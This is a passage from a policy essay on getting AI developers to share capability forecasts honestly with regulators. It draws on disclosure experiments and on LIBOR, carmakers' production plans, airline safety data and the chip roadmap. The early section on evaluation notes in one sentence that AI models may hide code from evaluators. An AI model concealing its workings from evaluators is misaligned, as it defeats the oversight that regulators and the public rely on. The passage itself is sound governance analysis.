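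Developers would still have reason to resist. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what AI companies may want to keep from outside evaluators, including model weights, architecture, training methods, data and details of safeguards. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance about every eight months, so a single leaked method could be valuable to a rival. Developers might also hide training data to avoid copyright claims. Abaluck's evaluators would need to see much of this material. Secure computers reduce the risk of a leak, but rivals who could see one company's forecast jump from 20% to 60% in a week would suspect a breakthrough.

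The evaluators also need complete records. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to show evaluators one version of a model and release another, and they suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Research plans and opinions are harder to track. Auditors can establish whether a company handed over the files it has, but not whether managers discussed their most alarming results only in person. The plan could encourage managers to avoid keeping written records, because written evidence of danger could lead to a pause.

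A developer might also learn to write records that produce low forecasts. Bucknall and colleagues warn that companies can tailor models to an evaluator's methods once they know them, which supports Abaluck's decision to keep the choice of evaluators secret. But only a few companies make frontier models, so a developer could test its documents on every model likely to be chosen as an evaluator.

Abaluck admits that regulators probably can't entirely stop AI models from hiding code from evaluators, and he wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts. That would be sensible, but a developer with honest records could then get a higher forecast because of what it might be hiding.

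Inspection removes the need to rely on a developer's stated beliefs, which nobody can check. Some records may be missing, but investigators know how to look for them. Nobody will know how good the evaluators' forecasts would be until someone tests the evaluators on real company data.

### Promising not to use forecasts for enforcement

A regulator that wants candid forecasts could promise not to use them to order a pause, impose a fine or start an investigation. Aviation regulators have long offered limited protections of this kind to people who report safety problems. In the formula above, the promise lowers B instead of raising K.

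Even small doubts about the promise can distort a developer's forecast. Suppose a testing institute offers a K of $1 million, and a broken promise would lead to scrutiny that costs the developer $50 million × r. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the promise will be broken, its expected stake is $500,000 × r, enough to make it understate its forecast by 25 percentage points. The distortion would stay within 5 points only if the developer put that chance at 0.2% or less.

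Developers have good reason to doubt a regulator's promise not to use their forecasts, because the regulator would be most tempted to break it when a forecast was most alarming. If a company privately reported a 90% chance that its next model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, most officials would feel they had to act. A law that barred them from using the forecast would be more credible than a policy they could change themselves.

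A regulator could reserve the right to act on forecasts of 90% or more. Developers with higher estimates would then report just under 90%, as with the 50% threshold for a pause. The regulator might guess what these reports meant, but acting on that guess would break its promise.

A regulator gives up less than it seems to by making a promise like this if developers would otherwise stay silent or lie. In the example where K is $1 million, the developer reports 0% without the promise, so the regulator gives up nothing it could have used. It does give something up when it could have obtained the same information through legal compulsion or inspection. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that mandatory incident reports help keep regulators able to enforce the rules, and it also calls for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. These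 aims can conflict because protection from enforcement is one of the strongest incentives a regulator can offer.

The regulator could protect only the forecast and remain free to act on the facts behind it. If a developer forecast 70% and its finished model then passed the cyber threshold, the regulator could still respond to the test result. To keep the forecast itself from leading to enforcement, the regulator would have to test every developer on the same schedule and never test a model more strictly because of its forecast. It would also need a rule for developers that try to protect damaging information by including it in a forecast.

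Another option is to give the forecasts to a body that has no enforcement powers and is forbidden to pass them to the regulator. The European arrangement combines collection and enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office plans to collect developers' forecasts, and the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories to the code of practice are keeping to it. A company could therefore reasonably suspect that a forecast it shared for planning might later influence how the Commission treats the company.

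A government might want both candid forecasts for preparation and Abaluck's inspections for enforcement, but the inspections could undermine the promise to keep the forecasts confidential. An evaluator reading a company's research notes would probably also find the forecast its staff had prepared in confidence for the body that receives them. Exempting such forecasts from inspection would protect the promise, but the company could then use them to hide its most alarming conclusions from the evaluators.

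## Laboratory experiments on sharing and withholding

Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying volunteers to act as firms. The experiments are small and most of the volunteers are students. But the experimenter knows exactly what information each player had, which outsiders can't know about a real company.

### Forecasts between trading partners

The experiment closest to sharing a capability forecast comes from supply chain research. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) studied a manufacturer that sends a private demand forecast to its supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. The forecast is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. The manufacturer wants plenty of capacity, so it has a reason to inflate the forecast.

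In a hypothetical example, demand will be 100 or 200 units with equal probability, and only the manufacturer knows which. The supplier pays $6 for each unit of capacity and receives $10 for each unit it sells. The manufacturer makes $5 on each unit and pays nothing for unused capacity, so it always forecasts 200. A supplier that understands this ignores the forecast. A second hundred units of capacity would cost $600 and bring in $1,000 only half the time, so the supplier builds 100. When demand is 200, the supplier misses $400 of profit and the manufacturer misses $500.

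Standard theory therefore predicts that such forecasts carry no information. In the laboratory, however, they carried some, and suppliers partly relied on them, even when players had no reputation to protect. Özer and colleagues attribute this to trust, which they found to be a matter of degree.

In the invented example, whether the supplier trusts the manufacturer matters only at some capacity prices. If capacity cost $2 a unit, the supplier would build all 200 units whatever the manufacturer said. At $6 a unit, the extra capacity would be profitable only if demand of 200 were at least 60% likely, so the supplier would have to decide how much to believe the manufacturer.

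These players were partners, and both earned more when the supplier believed a true forecast of high demand, whereas rival AI developers often gain when a competitor misjudges them. A government that prepares for a new capability is a little more like the supplier, since it must also spend money before it knows whether the spending is necessary. But a developer that fears scrutiny might not share the government's interest in being ready.

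### Rivals who can disclose or stay silent

In *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998), 96 students played rival producers for 16 rounds, in new pairs each round, and earned about $26 each. The price was 20 francs minus the pair's total output, and the unit cost was 2, 4 or 6 francs with equal probability. One player in each pair, the manager, might learn the cost in advance. Managers could not lie to their rivals. An informed manager could either reveal the cost or send a question mark, while an uninformed manager could send only a question mark.

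In the first experiment, both firms had the same cost. Theory predicts that managers will reveal a cost of 4 or 6, which discourages the rival from producing, and hide a cost of 2. In the second, only the manager's own cost was uncertain, and theory predicts that managers will reveal 2 or 4 and hide 6. If the rival knows for certain that the manager is informed, the manager should reveal every cost in both experiments, because the rival could infer a hidden cost from the manager's silence.

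The table gives the share of informed managers' opportunities in which they revealed each cost:

| Chance that the manager is informed | Shared cost of 2 | Shared cost of 4 | Shared cost of 6 | Own cost of 2 | Own cost of 4 | Own cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 92% | 56% | 68% | 46% |
| 90% | 57% | 75% | 100% | 34% | 58% | 44% |
| 100% | 28% | 35% | 53% | 50% | 29% | 35% |

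When the cost was shared and the manager might have been uninformed, managers disclosed selectively, roughly as predicted. When only their own cost was uncertain, managers showed no clear pattern of disclosure, and rivals did not change their output significantly in response to what managers disclosed. In this second experiment, a rival had to infer from a manager's low cost that the manager would produce more, and then decide to produce less. The models in which firms gain by sharing their own costs depend on rivals reasoning this way.

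The bottom row contradicts the theory. Managers whom everyone knew to be informed revealed a shared cost only 38% of the time, less often than managers who could pass for uninformed. Only eight managers played under each condition, so chance may have contributed to the difference. Ackert and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, ran a larger experiment in Cologne, with 210 students who earned about €21 each. After 20 practice rounds, they played 50 rounds in which the market was either weak or strong. Depending on the session, one or both firms in a pair might learn which it was, and a firm that learned this could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Both firms then chose quantities or prices. Pairs changed every round so that players could not build a relationship.

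| Firms choose | Products | Firm deciding whether to disclose | Revealed a weak market | Revealed a strong market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Identical | The only one that might know | 98% | 46% |
| Quantities | Identical | Either; both usually know | 86% | 56% |
| Quantities | Identical | Usually knows; its rival seldom does | 88% | 34% |
| Quantities | Identical | Seldom knows; its rival usually does | 88% | 57% |
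| Quantities | Different | The only one that might know | 82% | 14% |
| Prices | Different | The only one that might know | 39% | 95% |
| Prices | Different | Either; both usually know | 42% | 85% |

The direction matches the theory in every row. Firms that choose quantities want their rivals to think demand is weak, and firms that choose prices want them to think it is strong. But the theory predicts that players will always reveal helpful news and never unhelpful news, and these students revealed a good deal of both. At the end of the session, each player had to choose a disclosure rule in advance. Of the 90 who made this choice in the quantity markets above, 42 chose to reveal only a weak market, as predicted, 39 to reveal everything, 7 to reveal nothing, and 2 to reveal only a strong market.

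Jansen and Pollak suggest that the open players may have missed the strategic value of their information, disliked deceiving people, or wanted to reduce their uncertainty about what their rival would do. The small sums may also have mattered. In the setting in the first row, the rival produced about 105 units on average after silence, 109 after learning that the market was strong and 85 after learning that it was weak. If the informed firm then chose its best output, hiding a strong market earned it about one cent more a round at the experiment's exchange rate, and revealing a weak market earned it about five cents more. The students almost always revealed a weak market but hid a strong one only about half the time.

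Theory predicts the opposite behaviour for one of the two firms in a further setting, where the market was weak 90% of the time and that firm had only a 30% chance of learning whether it was weak or strong. A rival would normally expect this firm to be uninformed and to produce cautiously. The firm should therefore reveal a strong market, to prove that it will produce a lot, and hide a weak one. Students in this position did the reverse, revealing a weak market 94% of the time and a strong one 37% of the time. Like Ackert and colleagues' managers, they seem to have considered what the rival would learn about the market, but not what it would learn about their own firm.

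If developers behaved like these students and competed mainly through investment, they would readily tell rivals that progress across the field was slowing, but would more often withhold news that it was speeding up. An intermediary that passed forecasts to rivals would then tend to miss news of faster progress, which is what governments most need. If developers competed mainly on price, they would be more likely to share news of faster progress than news of a slowdown.

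### How receivers interpret silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, studied disclosure in a game with one sender and one receiver. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the number. In theory, a sender with any number above 1 should reveal it, so a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

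In the main sessions, 324 people played this game 45 times each. Senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it about 95% of the time, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Hiding a 2 earned them more on average than revealing it, because receivers guessed too high after silence. Receivers understood that almost nobody revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers.

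Jin and colleagues varied how much players could learn from experience. Two groups got no feedback. Players in the first kept the same role throughout, while those in the second switched roles at random. Play did not converge to full disclosure in either group. A third group switched roles and, after every round, learned the true number, whether the sender had revealed it and what the receiver had guessed. This group eventually reached the theoretical prediction. Giving the second group general statistics late in the session on how often senders disclosed each number did not have the same effect. Many people who hid low numbers cleverly as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

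Rivals in Jansen and Pollak's experiment interpreted silence much better. In the setting where only one firm might know the state of the market and firms chose quantities of identical products, the disclosure rates imply that the market was strong about 83% of the time when that firm stayed silent. A rival that inferred exactly this would have produced about 104 or 105 units, between its usual outputs for a weak and a strong market. Rivals actually produced 105 on average. In the two other settings where only one firm might be informed, the same calculation also comes within 2% of what rivals produced. The result fits Jin and colleagues' finding about feedback, since these players had 50 rounds of practice and could work out from the price after each round how strong the market had been.

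Governments would rarely get feedback this frequent or informative about a developer's silence. If a developer submitted one forecast a year, matching the experiment's 45 rounds would take 45 years. An intermediary could speed this up by asking ten short-range questions every quarter, though the answers for a single AI model would be closely related. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment also learned exactly what the silent sender had known, whereas an AI model's later success or failure on a test does not reveal the probability of success its developer had privately estimated. Officials might therefore continue to interpret silence too generously, which would give developers an incentive to withhold.

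### Rivals who meet again

Players who change partners every round can't reward or punish one another. Cason and Mason (1999), in *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets*, studied 45 two-seller markets that ran repeatedly under uncertain demand. Theory for one-off quantity competition predicts firms will not pool information about the demand they both face, but these sellers generally shared it when they could. Cason and Mason think the sellers probably shared because they disliked risk and wanted to reduce their uncertainty.

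Some sellers also appeared to conceal information to punish rivals that would not collude. This suggests that developers might stop contributing to a forecast pool to retaliate over other disputes, such as a rival's price cuts. Sellers produced less after sharing in some states of demand, but this is weak evidence that sharing made them collude, because they chose similar outputs in control treatments.

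Longer relationships can also support honesty. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* (Özer, Zheng and Ren, 2014) compared players in China and the United States and found that the prospect of a long-term relationship sustained trust among Chinese partners. Frontier developers deal with one another for years, so they may value a reputation for candour more than strangers in a laboratory do. But the finding again comes from trading partners, who have more to gain from trusting each other than rivals do.

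Some kinds of information help rivals collude more than others. In the experiment reported in *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020), a single non-binding conversation about future conduct was enough for competitors to divide up markets almost perfectly. When competitors instead exchanged detailed information about their recent conduct, prices rose only slightly. A capability forecast that reveals a planned release date or target market is closer to a conversation about future conduct. An intermediary could reduce the risk of collusion by asking only whether a model will pass a given test by a given date, and by not sharing the business plans behind the answer.

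### From students to AI developers

AI developers would probably disclose selectively too, and could well do so more than the students did. Students hid unhelpful news about half the time for roughly a cent a round, while a company might have millions of dollars at stake and staff whose job is to work out how competitors will react. Those staff would also be more likely to notice what a disclosure reveals about the company's own plans, which the students mostly overlooked. A company whose lawyers review each submission seems much less likely to reveal everything, as 39 of the students chose to do.

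Part of that openness may have come from personal discomfort with deceiving someone. This discomfort may be weaker in a company, where the engineer who makes a forecast may not decide what to send, and the person who sends it may never have seen the original number. On the other hand, a player who kept quiet about costs or demand couldn't hurt anyone outside these games. A manager willing to conceal a strong market from a competitor might still report a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

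The experiments by Ackert and colleagues, Jansen and Pollak, and Jin and colleagues did not let participants lie, so they can't show whether rivals would misreport a belief that nobody can check. Some evidence from other games suggests that people lie less than their interests would predict. Jansen and Pollak cite an experiment by Cai and Wang in which senders of unverifiable messages revealed more information than theory predicts. Jin and colleagues describe two experiments in which people could tell the truth, lie, or avoid a clear answer. In one, some players stayed silent even though silence cost them money. In the other, players with middling information sometimes sent vague messages. If developers' staff were similarly reluctant to lie, an intermediary might receive vague notes such as "some improvement in cyber skills" more often than false percentages, and it could respond by accepting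 only numbers.

More realistic experiments are feasible. *Trust among Executives* (Choi, Özer and Zheng, 2016) reports a forecast-sharing game played by executives with an average of 17 years' work experience, more than half of them in top-level posts at major organisations. The executives played partners in a supply chain, so a version for AI would need to make the players rivals, let them misreport a probability, and add a regulator that could respond to what they said.

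## How voluntary reporting worked in other industries

Companies in other industries have reported private information for decades, with far more at stake than the students had. Carmakers announced how many cars they planned to build, airlines pooled their flight data, and chipmakers wrote a joint forecast of their technology. Banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and theirs was the only one of these four schemes to collapse because of lying.

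### Banks and LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Every working day, a panel of banks sent estimates to the British Bankers' Association, a trade group. Lenders and traders used the result to set interest payments on contracts worth at least $300 trillion.

According to an article from Competition Policy International, the association asked each bank what rate it could borrow a reasonable amount at just before 11 a.m., if it asked for offers and accepted one. A bank could answer without borrowing anything. The association dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the middle eight. Outsiders couldn't check whether an answer was what the bank really believed, much as they couldn't check a developer's 70% forecast. The banks' answers were in one way even harder to check,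 because a bank that didn't borrow that morning never found out what it would have paid.

Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, give two reasons for banks to misreport their borrowing costs. A shift in LIBOR could make some of a bank's trades more profitable, and in a crisis a low estimate made the bank look creditworthy.

Dropping the extreme answers protected LIBOR from the traders less than it might seem. Suppose 16 banks honestly report 2.01%, 2.02% and so on up to 2.16%. The middle eight reports average 2.085%. If the bank at 2.12% reports 2.00% instead, the association ignores its answer, but the 2.04% report moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 2.075%, a drop of one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. A bank that owed three months' interest on $50 billion at LIBOR would save $1.25 million. If the four banks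 from 2.09% to 2.12% all reported 2.00%, LIBOR would fall by four basis points, even though the average would include none of their false answers.

Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman note in *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (2017) that moving LIBOR by even a fraction of a basis point can bring a bank substantial gains. Traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's estimates to raise or lower them, and the colleagues often obliged. The false estimates didn't have to be far off. In the example, the bank at 2.12% could lower LIBOR just as much by reporting 2.04% as by reporting 2.00%, and would attract less attention.

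Averaging the estimates didn't remove a bank's reason to report a low one, because the association published each bank's estimate with its name. During the financial crisis, a bank that answered honestly could look weaker than rivals that didn't. After journalists commented on Barclays' high estimates in 2007, its managers told staff to lower them. A bank could also have conflicting motives, if its trades would profit from a higher LIBOR but it wanted to report a low estimate to look sound. Outsiders therefore couldn't correct the estimates by assuming that every bank lied in the same direction.

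Regulators fined Barclays about $450 million in 2012, UBS $1.5 billion later that year and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015. In total, banks paid more than $9 billion over LIBOR and similar rates. But a bank could earn $450 million from 360 successful lies of the size in the example, and the fines came years after many of the lies.

Individuals were harder to punish. A London jury convicted the trader Tom Hayes in 2015, but the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2025 because the judge had not properly left the jury to decide whether the rates Hayes sought were genuine estimates. A developer accused of lying about a 70% forecast could likewise argue that the forecast was an honest opinion.

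In 2012 Martin Wheatley, soon to head the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended reforming LIBOR instead of abolishing it. Abrantes-Metz and Evans explain in *Will Wheatley's recommendations fix the LIBOR?* that he expected abolition to cause too much upheaval, uncertainty and litigation. A new administrator replaced the bankers' association, and the UK made manipulation a crime. Banks had to base their estimates on real transactions where possible, and the administrator waited three months before publishing each bank's estimate.

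But banks no longer made enough of these loans to support their estimates. For one currency and loan length, about a dozen banks submitted estimates every working day of 2016, although together they made only 15 suitable loans that year. Banks became uneasy about submitting estimates based on so little evidence. In 2017 the UK regulator said it would no longer press them to take part after 2021. Most versions of LIBOR ended in 2021, and the main dollar versions ended in mid-2023. The replacements, such as SOFR in the United States, are based on actual overnight loans.

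A benchmark based on real loans can still be manipulated when there are few of them. Suppose LIBOR were the simple average of the rates on one $100 million, three-month loan from each of 16 banks. A bank could raise the average by one basis point by paying 16 basis points too much on its own loan. This would cost the bank $40,000, compared with a possible gain of $1.25 million.

Coulter and colleagues propose basing the rate only on transactions and using fines to discourage manipulation. A bank could be fined if its transaction differed from a comparison rate, which would depend on other transactions and on rates inferred from banks' choices. They design these choices so that banks have no reason to distort them. This gives an unbiased estimate of the true rate, and they argue that it can work even in markets with few transactions.

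AI developers don't make transactions that directly reveal what they believe about a future model, so the closest equivalent may be what they spend to prepare for it. If a developer reports a 40% chance that a model will pass a cyber threshold but is already paying for security it would need only above that threshold, the intermediary could ask why. The developer might just be cautious, so spending is much weaker evidence than a loan at a known rate.

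Like AI developers, the LIBOR banks were a small group of rivals. Each knew more about itself than anyone else did, and each had investors who would react to what it reported. AI developers don't yet have trillions of dollars in contracts tied to a shared capability forecast, but a rule that could pause their models might give them just as strong a reason to lie.

### Carmakers' production plans

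American carmakers openly shared their production plans with rivals through a trade journal. By 1965, *Ward's Automotive Reports* was already publishing how many cars each company planned to build in a given month. The first figures appeared up to six months ahead, and the companies revised them as the month approached. The companies were not bound by these plans, and the journal could not verify them.

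*Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) matched nearly 7,000 of these plans with actual production between 1965 and 1995 at General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and, until it left the market in 1987, American Motors. The plans covered each company's total car production, not individual models.

The study used the distinction in oligopoly models between common demand and private costs. When Ford announces a high production plan, GM should raise its own plan if Ford's reflects strong demand, cut it if Ford's reflects low costs at Ford, and leave it unchanged if Ford's conveys no information.

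Doyle and Snyder tested which of these happened by comparing each company's new plan with its own and its rivals' previous plans. They controlled for the season, how far ahead each plan was made, and earlier announcements. When Ford's first plan was 1,000 cars higher, GM raised its next plan by about 196 cars. When Chrysler's was 1,000 higher, Ford raised its next plan by about 86 cars. They found no clear link between GM and Chrysler.

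The plans also predicted what rivals built. When GM's month-ahead plan was 1,000 cars higher, Ford built about 86 more, and when Ford's was 1,000 higher, Chrysler built about 211 more. Rivals evidently gave the announcements some weight.

Labour strikes provided a comparison, since a strike is public news about one company's ability to produce. If a strike reduced Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM built about 33,000 more. But when Ford announced a low plan, GM planned to build fewer cars. This supports the view that companies learned about overall demand for cars from each other's plans.

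The companies may instead have all got the same news about demand from elsewhere, with some reacting sooner. Doyle and Snyder doubt this because GM and Ford each responded to the other's earlier plans. That makes it unlikely that one company was always quicker, but GM could have got the news first in some cases and Ford in others.

Carmakers had a reason to announce their plans, since their suppliers and dealers needed to prepare. The simplest quantity models leave this reason out, and firms in those models lose profit by sharing such information.

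The plans were usually too high. Caruana and Einav's *Production Targets* used the same data and found that, six months ahead, the average plan was about 5% above actual production. The gap rose to about 10% two or three months ahead and then shrank. GM's plans started about 15% too high and came down steadily.

Caruana and Einav suggest that each company initially planned high to make its rivals cut back. A high plan was partly a commitment, because changing it cost money to rearrange shifts and parts orders. In their account, a company had less to gain from influencing rivals as production approached, so it started to reduce its plan.

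Doyle and Snyder, by contrast, argue that carmakers had little reason to overstate their plans, since rivals responded to high plans by producing more. Both explanations can be partly true, because news about demand could move all the companies' plans together in a particular month even if companies tended to plan high on average. Some of the gap may also be unintentional, because strikes, bad weather and missing parts can suddenly reduce production but rarely increase it.

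Caruana and Einav think that the published figures were usually close to the companies' real plans, partly because rivals could see a company hiring temporary workers or ordering windshields. Carmakers also needed people to believe them. In the late 1990s, Ford gave targets that were too high, so others in the industry ignored them and made their own forecasts, and Ford had to work hard to win back its credibility.

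In interviews reported in Caruana and Einav's *Online Appendix to "Production Targets"*, the analyst who collected the figures for *Ward's* said that there had been "some instances of fudging in the past". Others said that suppliers discounted the schedules that carmakers gave them directly. A financial analyst said that a low forecast could hurt a company's share price by making the company look pessimistic, while a high one could hurt it by suggesting that the company would build too many cars.

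The announcements may also have helped carmakers keep production low without an explicit agreement. According to the model in *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, companies should disclose more when they care more about long-term profit and when demand is weak, because weak demand reduces what they gain by raising production. The American carmakers' forecasts did become more frequent, longer-range and more accurate under those conditions. This is some evidence of tacit collusion, but weak demand might also lead suppliers and investors to ask for better forecasts.

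Doyle and Snyder couldn't rule out collusion either, since companies that maximised their joint profit would respond to news about demand in much the same way. They also cite the Sugar Institute, an American trade association that the Supreme Court ruled in 1936 had broken competition law. Its members apparently misreported little, so rivals can exchange information honestly and still harm their customers.

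Like AI developers, the carmakers were a few large companies forecasting their own future output. But anyone could compare a carmaker's production plan with its actual production within about six months, and the companies made these forecasts every month for decades. A frontier developer might release only a few major models a year, so it would take much longer to earn or lose a reputation for accurate forecasts.

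AI companies might also react more strongly to news about their rivals' long-term investments than carmakers did to monthly plans. Doyle and Snyder describe a study by Christensen and Caves, which found that pulp and paper companies were more likely to abandon a planned expansion after a rival announced one if the market was competitive, but less likely if it was concentrated. If frontier AI works like those concentrated markets, a forecast of a strong model may make rivals more determined to continue their own projects.

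### Airlines' safety data

Airlines have shared sensitive safety information through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched in 2007. The airlines contribute data recorded by their aircraft and reports in which pilots and other staff describe safety problems, including their own violations. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, keeps the data.

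*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) describes the rules for sharing airline safety data. Airlines remove information that would identify the company or its crews before they submit data. Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how the data will be stored, used and shared. A board that includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations must approve every analysis.

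The FAA also keeps the confidential data from its own airline inspectors. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access, mostly for people who managed the programme or served on its safety bodies. Some inspectors could join approved studies of their airline, under strict non-disclosure rules. A separate reporting programme lets employees admit violations without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisals.

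These protections made the data less useful for oversight. The Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74% of those who had heard of ASIAS said that national safety trends would help them oversee airlines. The FAA had promised inspectors these trends by the end of 2010, but later moved the date to December 2015. The office recommended giving inspectors combined trends without airlines' names, which would keep the basic protection. Even so, people who oversee safety evidently find it hard to leave relevant information unused.

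Membership grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, when the members operated 95% of flights in the FAA's main airline category. After the Colgan Air crash of 2009, the FAA urged airlines to set up voluntary reporting programmes, so some of the growth may have come from FAA pressure. The business aviation association NBAA (2019) reported that 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators were taking part by April 2019.

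Airlines could join ASIAS without sharing all their data. Of the 44 members in 2013, 39 supplied pilots' reports, but only 24 supplied flight recordings and 4 supplied cabin crews' reports. The recordings covered about 41% of flights. Many airlines lacked the equipment or had no reporting programme, while a few had a programme but gave ASIAS no data. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its recordings because it had too few maintenance staff to download them all.

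Airlines have good reason to share the data they collect. NBAA explains that many operators don't produce enough data to understand their own risks. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 100,000 flights. An airline with 50,000 flights a year would see it about once every two years, but a pool of 9 million flights, roughly what ASIAS had by 2013, would contain about 90 cases.

Members can also compare their performance with the industry's. Rosenkrans (2008) reports that airlines had no robust way to do this before ASIAS, even though many already collected recordings or staff reports. According to ASIAS's own history, members have been able to do so since 2010, using a combined figure that doesn't identify the other airlines.

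An airline gives up little commercially by sharing flight data. A rival can learn almost nothing about next year's fares or routes from a record of how steeply an aircraft descended. Rivals also gain little from another airline's crash if it makes passengers afraid to fly at all. Inspectors can't use the data to penalise an airline, so airlines have little reason to send false reports. AI developers would give away more by sharing capability forecasts, which also preview their products.

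ASIAS has produced some practical results. A study that began with unnecessary terrain warnings in Northern California helped to locate the same problem elsewhere. Between 2007 and 2013, a joint government-industry safety team identified 76 safety measures, 5 of which it developed using the programme's confidential data. That is a fairly modest contribution, and nobody knows how many accidents those measures prevented.

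The programme also mostly analysed past events. The FAA wanted it to identify risks before any incident, but in 2013 the Office of Inspector General said this was still several years away. A similar scheme for AI would therefore suit incidents and test results better than forecasts. Removing names would also be less effective with five developers than with 44 airlines, because details such as the size of a training run could reveal which developer had submitted a report.

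### The semiconductor roadmap

Chipmakers came closer to sharing capability forecasts. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, brought engineers together to agree on how chip technology would need to develop over the next 15 years. By the end of the decade, industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined, and the project became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

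Hundreds of engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories contributed their time and technical judgement. They worked in groups on subjects such as lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon. Every two years they published a full edition that anyone could read.

Engineers from chip companies negotiated shared tables of what the industry would need each year, such as smaller transistors or fewer defects. The companies did not submit separate confidential forecasts for someone to average. The engineers coloured an entry white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one that wasn't ready, and red if nobody knew how to meet the target. An engineer could agree that an entry should be red without revealing their company's next product.

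A company could still try to distort the tables. It might argue for a later date to make rivals complacent, or for a technical approach that suited its own factories. But a new generation of chips needed equipment and materials from many suppliers at about the same time, so a chipmaker that misled them about the date might find that an essential machine wasn't ready. This gave the companies a reason to be truthful about shared needs, though nobody has checked what their engineers said in meetings against the companies' private plans.

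The forecast probably influenced the progress it described. Suppliers used its dates to plan their research, while chipmakers knew that their rivals were reading the same dates and tried to beat them. The expected arrival of chips with a nominal feature size of 130 nanometres moved forward in each of these editions:

| Edition | Expected year for 130-nanometre chips |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
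| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

This was probably partly because companies treated the roadmap as a schedule to beat, and partly because engineers had underestimated how fast the technology was improving. Still, the roadmap couldn't make every forecast come true. The 2001 edition projected chip clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most processors stayed below 4 gigahertz because faster ones produced too much heat.

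A joint AI forecast could also speed up development. If developers all agreed that models would reach some cyber capability in 2028, each might decide that it had to get there in 2027. Chip companies wanted faster progress, so it didn't matter much to them if the roadmap encouraged it. But faster AI progress could leave an intermediary with less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

The project ended with its 2015 edition, published in 2016. Around 2000, roughly 20 companies made the most advanced chips. By 2015 only four were left: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. They could plan directly with the few suppliers they needed, and each had less reason to help the other three.

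Shrinking transistors had also begun to take more time and money, and the needs of phones and data centres increasingly shaped chip design. The American association turned to other research plans, and the engineering society IEEE took up a broader roadmap for whole computing systems. The old roadmap lasted for more than 20 years without any known scandal over lying, but it became less useful as the industry grew more concentrated. In its concentration, frontier AI already looks more like the chip industry of 2015 than that of 1992.

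### Why LIBOR was corrupted and the others lasted

LIBOR differed from the longer-lasting schemes mainly in how much reporters could earn from a false report, whether the truth became known, and whether reporters needed others to have accurate information.

| Scheme | Direct reward for a false report | When others could learn the truth | Why the reporter wanted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Trading profits and a sounder reputation | Usually never | Little reason on a given day |
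| Car production plans | Possible influence over rivals | Within about six months | Suppliers and dealers had to prepare |
| ASIAS | Very little | Recorders captured much of the data automatically | Better safety analysis and comparisons |
| Semiconductor roadmap | Possible influence over rivals and suppliers | Over several years | Suppliers had to have equipment ready |

Three other explanations fit the cases less well: whether companies were named, how many took part, and whether they trusted the organization holding their data. Publishing companies' names made LIBOR easier to corrupt, but carmakers' plans were also published under their names. Three or four carmakers kept announcing their plans for decades, so a small group can share information for a long time. Having a trusted organization hold the data helped ASIAS attract airlines, but better secrecy at the British Bankers' Association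 would not have stopped traders from trying to move LIBOR.

Four cases can't show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tended to occur together. All four schemes also lasted long enough to become well known. Companies may have abandoned many similar schemes after a year or two, and these would have left few records.

A capability forecast is easier to check than a LIBOR estimate because people eventually find out what the model can do. A developer that answered enough short-range questions could build a track record, as carmakers did. It would be harder to give developers the carmakers' incentive to be honest. Chip suppliers and power companies need to know how much computing a developer plans to buy, but not whether its next model can break into a hospital's computers.

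The intermediary would also have to monitor how others used its published figures. If investors traded contracts that paid out according to the aggregate forecast, developers could profit by moving it, as banks did with LIBOR. This could happen even if no regulator used the forecast.

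## What developers forecast in public and how accurate they have been

AI developers' public forecasts are harder to score than carmakers' production plans because there are few of them, they are loosely worded, and the company that makes a forecast often decides for itself whether it came true. A sharing scheme depends on whether developers foresee new capabilities better than outsiders do and whether their public dates tend to be too early or too late, and the forecasts still offer some evidence on both.

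### Powerful AI by early 2027

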